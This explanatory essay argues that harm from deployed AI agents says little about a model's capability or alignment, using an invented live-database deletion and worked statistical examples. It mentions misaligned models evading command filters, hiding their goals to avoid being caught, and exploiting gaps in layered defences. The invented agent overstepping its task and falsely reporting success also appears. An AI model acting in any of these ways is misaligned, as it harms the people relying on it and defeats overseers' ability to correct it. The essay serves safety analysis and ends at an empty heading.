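# Why harm in deployment is a poor signal of model capability or model alignment

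## What an AI agent incident is made of, and what people infer from it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. A person gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug in a program or filing the receipts from a trip, and the agent reads files, runs commands, checks the results and chooses its next step with little further help. Some agents have caused damage while working, for example by deleting company databases or breaking into strangers' computer systems. News of these incidents tends to include a judgment that the model has gone rogue, was never good enough for the job, or has become dangerously powerful.

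Any of these verdicts may be right, but a model cannot delete anything by itself. Software has to pass on its commands, somebody has to have given that software access, and what gets deleted has to matter. The more these other factors account for a harmful event in deployment (real use, as opposed to a test), the less the event can show about the model.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The harness, also called the scaffold, is the software around it. The harness assembles the model's input: standing instructions from the developer (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and the results of earlier steps. It sends this text to the model and checks the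 reply for a request to use a tool. If there is one, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or something stops it.

Tools are the programs the model can call through the scaffold, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Permissions determine what those tools may access or change and which actions need a person's approval first. The environment consists of the files, databases and websites the agent works with. Safeguards are protective measures, such as backups and filters, that can be part of any of these components or outside the agent. The last component is the person responsible for supervising the agent, who may not do so in practice.

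Writers divide an agent into components differently. Anthropic counts instructions and guardrails as part of the harness. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, separates the harness from the environment and from the "platform", the commercial or institutional channel through which a customer gets the agent. These differences matter less than Liu's conclusion that anyone assessing a deployed agent should assess the model and its harness as a pair. A newspaper report that names only the model after an accident leaves out the agent's other components.

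### A session that goes wrong

In an invented case, a developer at a small online shop asks a coding agent to tidy up the test database, which is full of junk orders. The model generates a request to read the project's settings file, where a line labelled as the test database gives an address. The address is actually that of the live database, because a colleague changed it while investigating a bug that appeared only with real customers and forgot to change it back. The model generates a request for a list of tables, and then a command to empty the one called "orders". The developer has switched on automatic approval, so the scaffold runs the command at once. The password in the settings file gives full rights to the database, so the command empties the live table. The model then generates a message that the test database is now clean. The last backup of the live database is nine days old.

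The model could have prevented this by comparing the address with others in the project, or by checking the newest order, which a customer had placed four minutes earlier. The scaffold could also have prevented it, by holding every deleting command for confirmation and showing the address beside it. The scaffold might even be mostly at fault. Suppose the colleague had left a warning at the bottom of the settings file, and the scaffold cut long files short before passing them to the model. The model could not have read the warning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a milder example of the same fault, in which a coding agent fails to correct a bug because it does not see all the error messages.

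The accident would have been impossible if the agent's tool had reached only the test server, or if its password had not allowed it to delete live records. The developer could have named the database in the request or asked for a list of what the agent planned to delete. The system prompt could have required the agent to count the rows first. The colleague could have restored the setting. A recent backup would have made the data easy to restore, though it would not have prevented the deletion.

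People sometimes turn off human supervision, which seems the obvious remedy, as the developer did here. Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, adds that users approve single operations while the damage comes from the sequence, so a log of forty-seven approvals may give no indication of where they lead. Past success also weakens supervision. The taxonomy in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) is based on 695 documented incidents, including some in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

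Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a chain of causes from accident investigation. Their chain has system factors (training, system prompt, scaffold), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and what they call cognitive errors, meaning visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The cognitive error is closest to the harm, which is one reason it attracts attention, but the other factors give rise to it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) divides unintended harm into failures on the agent's side, failures of an operator who misconfigures the agent or gives it too much scope, and cases where outside content redirects the agent. The shop's accident fits at least two of these categories.

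### Incident, capability, propensity, alignment

Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. They quote the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s list of harms, which covers injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and legal obligations, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. People in aviation and medicine collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and it is useful to define "incident" just as broadly here, as an event in which an agent's use caused harm or came close to it.

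Some reported incidents involve no actual harm, only proof that it could happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public disclosures, records whether a real party suffered a consequence or a researcher only showed that one was possible. It separately records who acted, since in some cases a person did the damage by following a system's output.

Capability is what a model can do when it is set up well and tries. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that capabilities hold "in specific conditions", and those conditions can greatly affect performance. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 48.1% on a set of short programming problems unaided and 95.1% inside a scaffold that let it work in repeated rounds. The higher score beat that of the newer GPT-4 answering in one attempt.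 Someone who had seen only the unaided runs would have badly underestimated what GPT-3.5 could do.

Propensity is how often a model takes a given kind of action in a given kind of situation, or, as *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has it, what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics. In a standard model from educational testing, the chance of success at a task is

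P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ mark the lower and upper ends of the band in which the task goes well, and A rescales the result so that it peaks at 1. Too little or too much of the tendency causes failure. In the shop, an agent with too little caution empties the table without checking, and one with too much asks about every command until the developer switches the questions off. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of models and predicted their performance better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They also object that existing propensity tests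 often mix the two because the test situations vary in difficulty.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as how far a model or system tends to use its abilities in ways that fit human intentions, values or norms. Alignment is therefore a propensity, a pattern across many situations, whereas an incident is one event. The pattern also changes with the setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models were as chatbots.

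### Misalignment or mistake

For a single act, a narrower distinction is more useful. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm the developer did not intend. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the alignment research site Alignment Forum, applies the same test to the user's intent. Combined, the two definitions count an act as misaligned if the model did it knowing that it went against what its users or developers intended.

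The remedy depends on whether the model acted out of confusion or on purpose. The post argues that a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to delete something will find a way around it.

Yet the shop's deletion could be either a mistake or a misaligned act, because the command would be identical. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the model reasoned that the address looked live but the "test" label must be right, it judged badly, and most people would call the deletion a mistake. If it reasoned "this is the live database, but clearing it will finish the task", the deletion would be misaligned. The case is harder to classify if the model remarks on the odd address at step three and its reasoning doesn't mention the address again before the deletion at step nine. The post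 raises the possibility that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another, in which case there may be no clear answer to whether the model knew the database was live when it deleted it.

Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word "know" very broadly. They include a model with an "instinctive" bias picked up in training, and one that training has led to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. By that definition, a habit of skipping checks that a model learned because training rewarded finished tasks might count as misalignment, though many engineers would call it carelessness. Investigators can rarely tell the two apart from the act alone, so their main method is to re-run the session with parts of it changed.

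### Four inferences

The simplest inference from an incident, that harm shows misalignment, holds only if the model knew what it was doing. If the agent wiped the orders without knowing what they were, the loss doesn't show that it disregarded what its user wanted.

Others conclude that harm shows incompetence, since a competent agent would have told a live database from a test one. Still others conclude that it shows dangerous capability, since the agent found a password, connected to a company's live system and destroyed its records in under a minute. The same event can support both conclusions because recognising a hazard and carrying out an action are different abilities. Harm of this sort requires an agent that can write a working command but pays too little attention to what the command will affect, so a weaker model that garbled the command would have left the orders intact.

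Even so, neither inference is reliable. A model that can tell a live environment from a test environment may not check which one it is in, which is a matter of propensity. Emptying a database table takes one line of code, so doing it is not evidence of unusual capability. Breaking into a well-defended network would be evidence of it, because that is difficult.

People also infer that a model is safe because it has caused no harm so far. The strength of that inference depends on exposure, the amount and kind of use in which harm could have occurred, and public records of incidents seldom include it. Suppose the shop's agent had cleared the test database every Friday for two months before the colleague changed the setting. The model would have written the same command each time, also without checking, and nobody would have had any harm to report.

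Journalists draw these inferences first, often from very little evidence. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Developers have to choose a fix, and Wang and colleagues point out that the right one for a deletion depends on whether the model was careless, had too much authority or misunderstood its task. If the problem was a password left where the agent could use it, retraining the model costs a lot of money and doesn't fix the problem.

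Regulators have begun to write the distinctions into their rules. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must consider a model's propensities and its affordances (roughly, what its deployment allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. The law firm BCLP notes that the code lists misalignment with human intent and lack of reliability as separate propensities. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents can leave little time to find out what information a model had. BCLP gives them as two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

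Insurers have to decide what to charge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists insurance among the ways to reallocate risk and reward long-term investment in safety, but a premium based only on which model the shop uses would give it no reason to fix its passwords. Safety researchers have to decide whether to raise an alarm. If they treat deliberate subversion as an accident, the model stays in use behind a filter it can evade. Blaming misalignment for a problem caused by an outdated settings file adds to what *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes as a pattern of sensationalism, which makes a later, true case harder to believe.

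## Why a harmful outcome does not identify its cause

Inferring that a model is misaligned from a deleted database means reasoning from an effect to one of its possible causes. Doctors and courts face the same problem when they try to identify the cause of an illness or injury, and statisticians have worked out how much an effect can reveal about its cause. That depends mostly on what else could have produced the same harm.

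### A diagram of causes

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one box to another means that changing the first and nothing else would change the chances of the second. A diagram of an agent incident could have five boxes on the left, for the model's disposition (aligned or not), its capability, its permissions, the task and the safeguards, each with an arrow to a single box on the right labelled "harm". In the online shop's accident, only the first two boxes describe the model, which had a habit of not checking and the ability to write a working command. The other three are a password with full rights, a request to clear out a database, and the lack of a confirmation step.

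Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reduce such a diagram to a product:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the level of automation and S is the size of the loss. The middle term is the chance that a failure leads to harm. The paper's hypothetical lender uses AI to decide 1,000 loan applications a month, and the system fails on 3% of them. If 85% of the failures go through unreviewed, the lender makes 25.5 harmful decisions a month. If reviewers let only 15% through, it makes 4.5. The model is the same in both cases, so anyone who judged it by the number of harmful decisions would be measuring the effect of the review.

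The paper is theoretical and presents no data. Its formula assumes that automation doesn't affect how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah concede that this assumption may be false, for instance because automated systems handle more cases and therefore more unusual ones.

Srivastava and Sah also make the mistake that the formula should prevent. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after a configuration error reactivated old code. They treat the $440 million as the expected loss, divide it by an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million and an automation level of 0.9, and conclude that the chance of failure was about 98%. But an expected loss is an average over many software releases, including those in which nothing goes wrong. A firm with a 1% chance of failure would have lost just as much when it failed.

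### How much one incident is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to reason from harm to misalignment. In terms of odds (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9), it reads:

odds after the harm = odds before × P(harm | misaligned) / P(harm | not misaligned)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often harm would occur if the model were misaligned with how often it would occur if the model were not. If the ratio is 1, the harm does not change the odds, however shocking it is.

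Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a misaligned disposition and, independently, a 30% chance that the agent's permissions are faulty. For each combination, the table gives a hypothetical chance of harm and the expected number of harmful sessions in 100,000.

| Disposition | Permissions | Share of sessions | Chance of harm | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
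| aligned | sound | 63% | 0.001 | 63 |
| aligned | faulty | 27% | 0.05 | 1,350 |
| misaligned | sound | 7% | 0.02 | 140 |
| misaligned | faulty | 3% | 0.10 | 300 |

Harm occurs in 1,853 sessions, and the model is misaligned in 440 of those, or about 24%. The investigator started at 10%, so harm is evidence of misalignment, but only weak evidence. Misaligned models cause harm in 4.4% of their sessions and other models in 1.57%, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. The same harm raises the investigator's probability that permissions were faulty from 30% to 89%.

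The investigator now checks the permissions. If they were faulty, only the second and fourth rows remain, and the chance of misalignment falls from 24% to 300 in 1,650, about 18%. If they were sound, it rises to 140 in 203, about 69%. In both cases the estimate changes without anyone examining the model. Statisticians call the fall "explaining away", meaning that finding one sufficient cause of an event weakens the case for another. Faulty permissions don't completely clear the model, because misalignment still doubles the chance of harm when permissions are faulty. When permissions are sound, misalignment multiplies that chance by twenty, so an accident in a well-secured system is much more informative about the model's alignment.

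Explaining away depends on how the causes combine. Suppose instead that a misaligned model can do nothing without excess permissions, and that an aligned model does no damage with them, so that the chance of harm is 0.10 with both problems and 0.001 otherwise. Harm then raises misalignment to 77%, and finding faulty permissions raises it further, to 92%. In general, one cause explains the other away only if

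P(harm | both) × P(harm | neither) < P(harm | first only) × P(harm | second only).

A confused agent with a full-rights password can easily empty a table, so an emptied table fits the original numbers. An agent that used a stray password to switch off its own monitoring would be closer to the second case, and the availability of the password would do little to excuse the model.

### Looking only at the harmful cases

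Misalignment and faulty permissions are independent across the 100,000 sessions, but not among the 1,853 harmful ones. An analyst who had only the harmful sessions would find misaligned models in 18% of those with faulty permissions and 69% of those with correct permissions, and might wrongly conclude that correct permissions cause misalignment.

Joseph Berkson, a biostatistician at the Mayo Clinic, described this error in hospital records in the 1940s. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear related among hospital patients, because either one can put a person in hospital. In the causal diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, a shared effect of two causes is called a "collider", and selecting cases by a collider creates associations between its causes. Harm is a collider, so even a complete list of AI incidents, with none unreported, would give misleading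 correlations between their causes.

A session without harm is also evidence, but with the numbers in the table it lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.7%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, draws on a much longer record. It argues that Anthropic's earlier models were not good enough at concealment to hide coherent misaligned goals across very heavy use, so the lack of warning signs is evidence that they had no such goals. The update also describes an exception, a misaligned model that does nothing noticeable, perhaps for months, because it judges the risk of getting caught to be too high. A clean record is about as likely for such a model as for an aligned one, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 1. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence when models are better at concealment, and Anthropic gave the argument from missing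 warning signs less weight for Mythos Preview because the model's capabilities had jumped so far.

### Confounding by indication

Comparing the harm rates of two models can mislead, just as interpreting a single incident can. The comparison can fail because of a confounder, a factor that affects both which model people use and whether harm occurs.

The most relevant kind of confounding is what medicine calls confounding by indication. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* defines it as occurring when the reason for prescribing a drug is itself associated with the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of COX-2 inhibitors, a class of painkillers that doctors are more likely to prescribe to patients at risk of bleeding in the stomach or gut. Those patients bleed more often anyway, so the drug can look like the cause. Insulin can seem to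 cause heart attacks for a similar reason, because doctors often prescribe it late in diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already high. New drugs are especially prone to this problem, according to *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies*, because doctors often give them to a particular type of patient.

People choose AI models in a similar way. Anthropic (2026) found that users pick Opus, then its most capable class of model, for tasks that earn higher wages. The Decoder reports that 55% of paying users chose Opus for coding and 45% for educational tasks, and that customers who connect their own software to the models responded about twice as strongly to task complexity.

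Harder tasks also tend to get less supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Newer users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had partly changed how they supervised it. Still, a model that attracts expert users and difficult work will run with fewer approvals, regardless of its propensities.

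Suppose the lender in Srivastava and Sah's example adopts a new model that fails on 1.5% of applications, half as often as the old one, and is so impressed that it stops reviewing most decisions. Harmful decisions rise from 4.5 to 12.75 a month, even though the model fails less often per application. A shift towards harder tasks can also increase harm when the model has improved, and can even reverse the ranking of two models when their results are pooled across tasks.

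Anthropic describes this pattern in the system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Mythos Preview, which it calls the best-aligned model it had released and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A stronger model can do more damage when it goes wrong, its methods are harder for a casual observer to follow, and users have good reason to give it more access and watch it less. The argument is sound, but the claim that alignment had improved rests on Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic reports that it struggled to reproduce, in its automated tests, the long sessions on networked computers in which the worst incidents occurred.

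A fair comparison of models has to correct for how hard the task was before anyone chose a model, because that difficulty is a true confounder. Permissions that people widen because a model is strong are part of how capability leads to harm, so whether to correct for them depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether to switch models should include the effect of wider permissions, because it will probably widen them too. Someone judging the model itself should compare models under the same permissions.

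To separate a drug's effects from those of the illness, medical researchers often compare the drug with another prescribed for the same condition and measure how ill the patients were to begin with. The equivalent for agents would be to compare models on the same kinds of task with the same permissions. That requires records of the tasks and permissions, which even a developer may lack. Anthropic, for example, has limited visibility into the systems its customers build, so an agent that seems to act alone may have a human reviewer at a later step.

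### Effects of causes and causes of effects

A randomised trial removes confounding because chance decides which model handles which session, but even a perfect trial doesn't show what caused a given incident.

*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The first is a question about the effects of a cause, which studies of other patients can answer. The second is about the cause of an effect, and it depends on whether a woman who took the drug would have developed diabetes without it, which nobody can observe. The court found the first claim arguable only for the highest dose, and it rejected the second for the women whose cases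 it examined.

For the online shop, "would another model delete fewer live databases?" is a question of the first kind, and "did the choice of this model cause the deletion?" is a question of the second kind. Answering the second also requires an alternative to compare with. Dawid and Musio ask whether the drug's effect means the effect of 80 mg compared with none or with 40 mg. In the shop, the alternative could be a different model, the same model with a confirmation step, or a developer working by hand, and each could give a different answer.

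The 24% in the worked example is the chance that the model was misaligned, given that harm occurred. It is not the answer to either question. A misaligned model can still cause an accident that an aligned one would have caused too. Dawid and Musio make the same point about a patient with diabetes. Even if we infer from her diabetes that she took Lipitor, she may have developed diabetes for another reason.

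### The probability of necessity

Pearl's measure for the second kind of question is the probability of necessity, or PN. It is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did in fact occur. For a harm that occurred while model A was in use, with model B as the alternative:

PN = P(no harm under B | A was used and harm occurred)

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what data can reveal about it. With randomised data, or any data free of confounding, PN lies between two limits:

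max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, P(no harm | B) / P(harm | A))

RR is the risk ratio, the harm rate under A divided by the harm rate under B. Suppose a very large trial finds 3 harms per 1,000 sessions with A and 2 per 1,000 with B. The risk ratio is 1.5, so the chance that a given harm under A would have been avoided with B is at least 1 − 1/1.5, or one third. The upper limit is 1, because the share of sessions without harm under B (0.998) divided by the harm rate under A (0.003) is far above 1.

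A bigger trial would not narrow this range. Suppose A would cause 3 harms in 1,000 sessions and B would cause 2 in the same sessions. If B would fail in two of the three sessions where A fails, perhaps because misleading files cause both models to fail, using B would avoid only one of A's three harms. If B would fail in two other sessions, using it would avoid all three. The harm rates are the same in both cases. A trial runs each session with only one model, so it cannot show how often both would fail in the same session. Researchers can rerun a recorded agent session with another model, though even the same model may act differently the second time.

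PN is exactly one third if B never causes a harm that A would have avoided. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for many poisons, since exposure to them rarely protects anyone, but poor for two language models, since each will catch some errors that the other misses.

Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before holding someone responsible, because the lower limit on the probability of causation then exceeds 50%. But *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that a ratio below 2 means only that nobody can be sure the probability exceeds 50%. A court that rejected a claim against model A because its risk ratio was 1.5 might be rejecting a case in which model B would certainly have avoided the harm.

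More detailed data can narrow the range. Dawid and Musio show how to calculate the limits separately for different groups and then combine them. In the worked example, misalignment raises the chance of harm from 0.05 to 0.10 when permissions are faulty, so it was necessary for at least half of the 300 harms in that group. With sound permissions, it was necessary for at least 95% of the 140 harms. The chance that misalignment caused a given harm is therefore at least 15% (283 of 1,853), and the upper limit is 24%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits using incomplete knowledge of which arrows exist in the causal diagram. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves a single formula for the tightest possible limits with any number of treatments and outcomes, so the method also works for several models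 and several grades of harm.

Sometimes a trial and field records together give an exact answer when neither could alone. Tian and Pearl invent a drug trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it. From the trial alone, the lower limit of PN is one eighth. Outside the trial, patients choose for themselves, and half take the drug. Of every 1,000 who take it, 2 die, and of every 1,000 who decline it, 28 die. Because half of all patients decline the drug, the deaths among them amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, which is exactly how many would die if nobody took it. So everyone who would die without the drug is among those who decline it, which means the drug must have killed the takers who died, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl contrived the figures to get this result, but the method would also apply to a company that ran a randomised trial of two models and kept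 records of which one its customers chose.

### Stating how much is unknown

Most evidence on AI harm comes from real-world use, without randomisation. One response is to report a range, using an approach called partial identification, which the economist Charles Manski developed. Researchers work out every value of a quantity that fits the data, and explicitly state any assumptions they add.

Suppose users chose freely between A and B, half of all sessions ran on each, and the harm rates were again 3 and 2 per 1,000. If A had handled every session, its own half would have contributed 1.5 harms per 1,000 sessions overall. The data don't show how A would have done in the other half, where anywhere from none to all of the sessions might have ended in harm. A's overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.5 to 501.5 per 1,000, and B's, by the same reasoning, from 1 to 501. Using A instead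 of B for every session could prevent up to 499.5 harms per 1,000 sessions or add up to 500.5. With two options and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for this difference always spans 100 percentage points and includes zero.

Assumptions can narrow this range. If we assume that neither model would have exceeded 10 harms per 1,000 in the other's sessions, the effect of using A lies between 4.5 fewer harms per 1,000 and 5.5 more. That range is a hundred times narrower, though it still includes zero, and readers can see which assumption narrowed it and reject that assumption if they disagree. Srivastava and Sah propose similar limits for incident databases, with a range that widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

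The E-value, which the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Ding introduced, approaches the problem from the other side. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* defines it as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need, with both the exposure and the outcome, to account for the whole observed link:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, this gives 2.37. If A and B were equally safe, a hidden factor could still produce the observed difference if it were 2.37 times as common among A's users and multiplied the risk of harm by 2.37. A factor with a larger effect on risk could produce the same difference with a smaller gap in how common it is, and vice versa. In the worked example, faulty permissions raise the risk of harm about nineteen-fold. Two identical models would then show a risk ratio of 1.5 if 48% of one model's users and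 30% of the other's had faulty permissions. A gap of that size between two groups of customers would not be surprising.

An E-value therefore means little until researchers compare it with plausible confounders. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this comparison, and also recommends calculating the E-value for the confidence interval as well as for the estimate. If the rates of 3 and 2 per 1,000 came from only 1,000 sessions each, chance alone could explain the difference.

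One objection to all these methods is that their ranges are too wide to guide a decision. A range from one third to 1 will not help an insurer set a premium. Tian and Pearl show that without the assumption of no confounding, field data alone can leave PN anywhere between 0 and 1, and so can experimental data alone. The objection is fair when someone has to assign blame for a particular loss.

This argument has less force when the decision is about what to change, because that depends on what effect each change would have. After the harm in the worked example, the chance of harm in the next session with the same agent is 5.4%. Repairing the permissions would cut it to 0.6%, while replacing the model with an aligned one would cut it only to 4.5%. The operator should therefore repair the permissions first, even without knowing what caused the accident. This advice depends on sound permissions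 restraining a misaligned model. If such a model could get round them, and caused harm in 10% of sessions whether or not they were faulty, the chance of harm would be 4.2% after repairing the permissions and 3.5% after replacing the model.

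## What reliability engineering says about failure counts

In the worked example, fixing an agent's permissions cut its chance of causing harm by a factor of nine while the model stayed the same. Software reliability engineers have long known about this kind of effect. They treat a failure rate as a property of a system in a particular use, and they have worked out how little they can infer about any one part from a count of failures, even a count of zero.

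### The operational profile

*Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) gives the standard description of a system's use, the operational profile, which lists everything the system does and the probability of each item. Musa (1999) illustrates it with a product that forwards phone calls. Answered voice calls to people without a pager make up 18% of its work, unanswered ones 17%, and faxes 15%.

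The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

failure rate = sum over all operations of (share of use × chance of failure)

Suppose the product fails on one fax in 1,000 and on one in 100,000 other operations. With Musa's profile, it fails about 16 times in 100,000 operations. The same software will fail once in 100,000 operations for a customer who never receives a fax, and about 60 times for an office where faxes make up 60% of the traffic.

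Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say that "the reliability of a software product" is an imprecise way of referring to its reliability in a given environment. They note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Engineers could not convert one site's reliability figure into another's, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was.

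The problem is worse for AI agents because people can ask them for almost anything, while a phone-forwarding product has a fixed list of operations. An agent's profile would also have to include permissions and safeguards.

### How a pooled rate can reverse

Suppose two models have each handled 100,000 sessions, some with high permissions and some with low.

| Sessions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
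| High-permission | 180 harms in 90,000 (2.0 per 1,000) | 30 harms in 10,000 (3.0 per 1,000) |
| Low-permission | 1 harm in 10,000 (0.1 per 1,000) | 18 harms in 90,000 (0.2 per 1,000) |
| All | 181 harms in 100,000 (1.81 per 1,000) | 48 harms in 100,000 (0.48 per 1,000) |

Model A has the lower rate in both groups, yet its overall rate is nearly four times B's. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because A does most of its work with high permissions, where both models cause more harm. Customers may give A high permissions more often because they trust it more, which would be a case of confounding by indication.

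Applying both sets of rates to the same profile corrects for this. With B's mix of sessions, A would cause 0.29 harms per 1,000 sessions and B would cause 0.48. With A's mix, A would cause 1.81 and B would cause 2.72. The totals depend heavily on the mix, but A causes fewer harms than B with either one.

Splitting the data, however, leaves fewer harms in each group, which makes comparisons less certain. A's advantage in low-permission sessions is based on a single harm. If A were as harmful as B there, it would cause two harms in 10,000 sessions on average, but it would still cause one or none about 41% of the time. High-permission sessions also differ from one another, for instance in task difficulty, and an analyst who keeps dividing them will soon have groups with no harms.

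### Failed parts and failed systems

A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires. A system can survive such a failure if a backup takes over, and it can also cause a disaster when no component has failed. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives the losses of the Ariane 5 rocket and the Mars Polar Lander as examples. In both, every component worked as planned, but the components' behavior had effects on the whole system that the designers had not foreseen.

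Users seldom see the difference between a component's failure and the system's. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* points out that they judge a product by the reliability of the whole system it belongs to. With a language model, even an expert may struggle to tell the two apart, because nobody has specified the right output for every input. The model in the online shop failed as a component only if its job included doubting a label in a settings file.

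When a warning light comes on in an aircraft, mechanics remove the suspect unit and send it to a workshop, which often reports "no fault found". *No Fault Found Events in Maintenance Engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most avionics engineers put the share of such cases at 30% to 50% for any given system. Time pressure is one reason. If any of three units might be faulty, replacing all three can be quicker than finding the faulty one, and the workshop then receives two working units as well. At the 50% rate, an airline that counted every removal as a failure would record twice as many failures as its equipment had. A company that changes its model after every accident similarly assumes that the model was at fault each time.

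A part that passes its test may still be faulty, because the workshop may be unable to recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared. An intermittent connection, for example, may open only in flight. Cranfield University's *What are the safety implications of no fault found?* treats this false negative as the dangerous case, since it puts a faulty part back into service. Khan and colleagues report that some British aerospace engineers prefer "fault not found" to "no fault found", because the usual phrase suggests that there was probably no fault. The same caution applies when a developer tests a model after an accident and sees nothing wrong.

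### Layers of defence

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Nearly every accident combines "active failures", which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, with "latent conditions", which are weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier and that may lie dormant for years. In the online shop, the deleting command was the active failure, and the full-rights password and the misleading label were latent conditions.

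An accident count depends on both the number of dangerous acts and the quality of the defences. Suppose one model issues 100 destructive commands in a million sessions. A confirmation step stops 90% of them and a restricted password stops 90% of the rest, so one does damage. Another model issues two such commands in the same number of sessions, with no defences, and both do damage. Judged by harm, the first model looks twice as safe, though it issues fifty times as many dangerous commands. Counting the blocked commands too would correct this mistake. James Reason similarly wants organisations to collect reports of near misses, because they reveal recurrent error traps before anyone gets hurt.

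The multiplication works only if the defences fail independently, and they often don't. Time pressure and understaffing, two of Reason's latent conditions, can weaken several defences at once. A developer who switches on automatic approval may well also hand over a password with full rights.

Reason criticises the "person approach", which blames accidents on the carelessness or bad character of whoever made the last mistake. He grants that blaming individuals is "emotionally more satisfying than targeting institutions", but says it obscures the fact that the best people often make the worst mistakes and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors in different people. Blaming the model for every agent accident has the same weakness.

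The comparison with people has limits. Reason's advice is based on the premise that we cannot change the human condition, only the conditions in which humans work. But developers can retrain a model, and the change reaches every copy, so fixing the model is sometimes the best remedy. In the cheese metaphor, holes also line up by chance, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes this emphasis on randomness rather than deliberate action. A model that was trying to cause harm could look for the holes, and multiplying the failure rates of the defences would then greatly underestimate the chance of harm.

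### Accidents as failures of control

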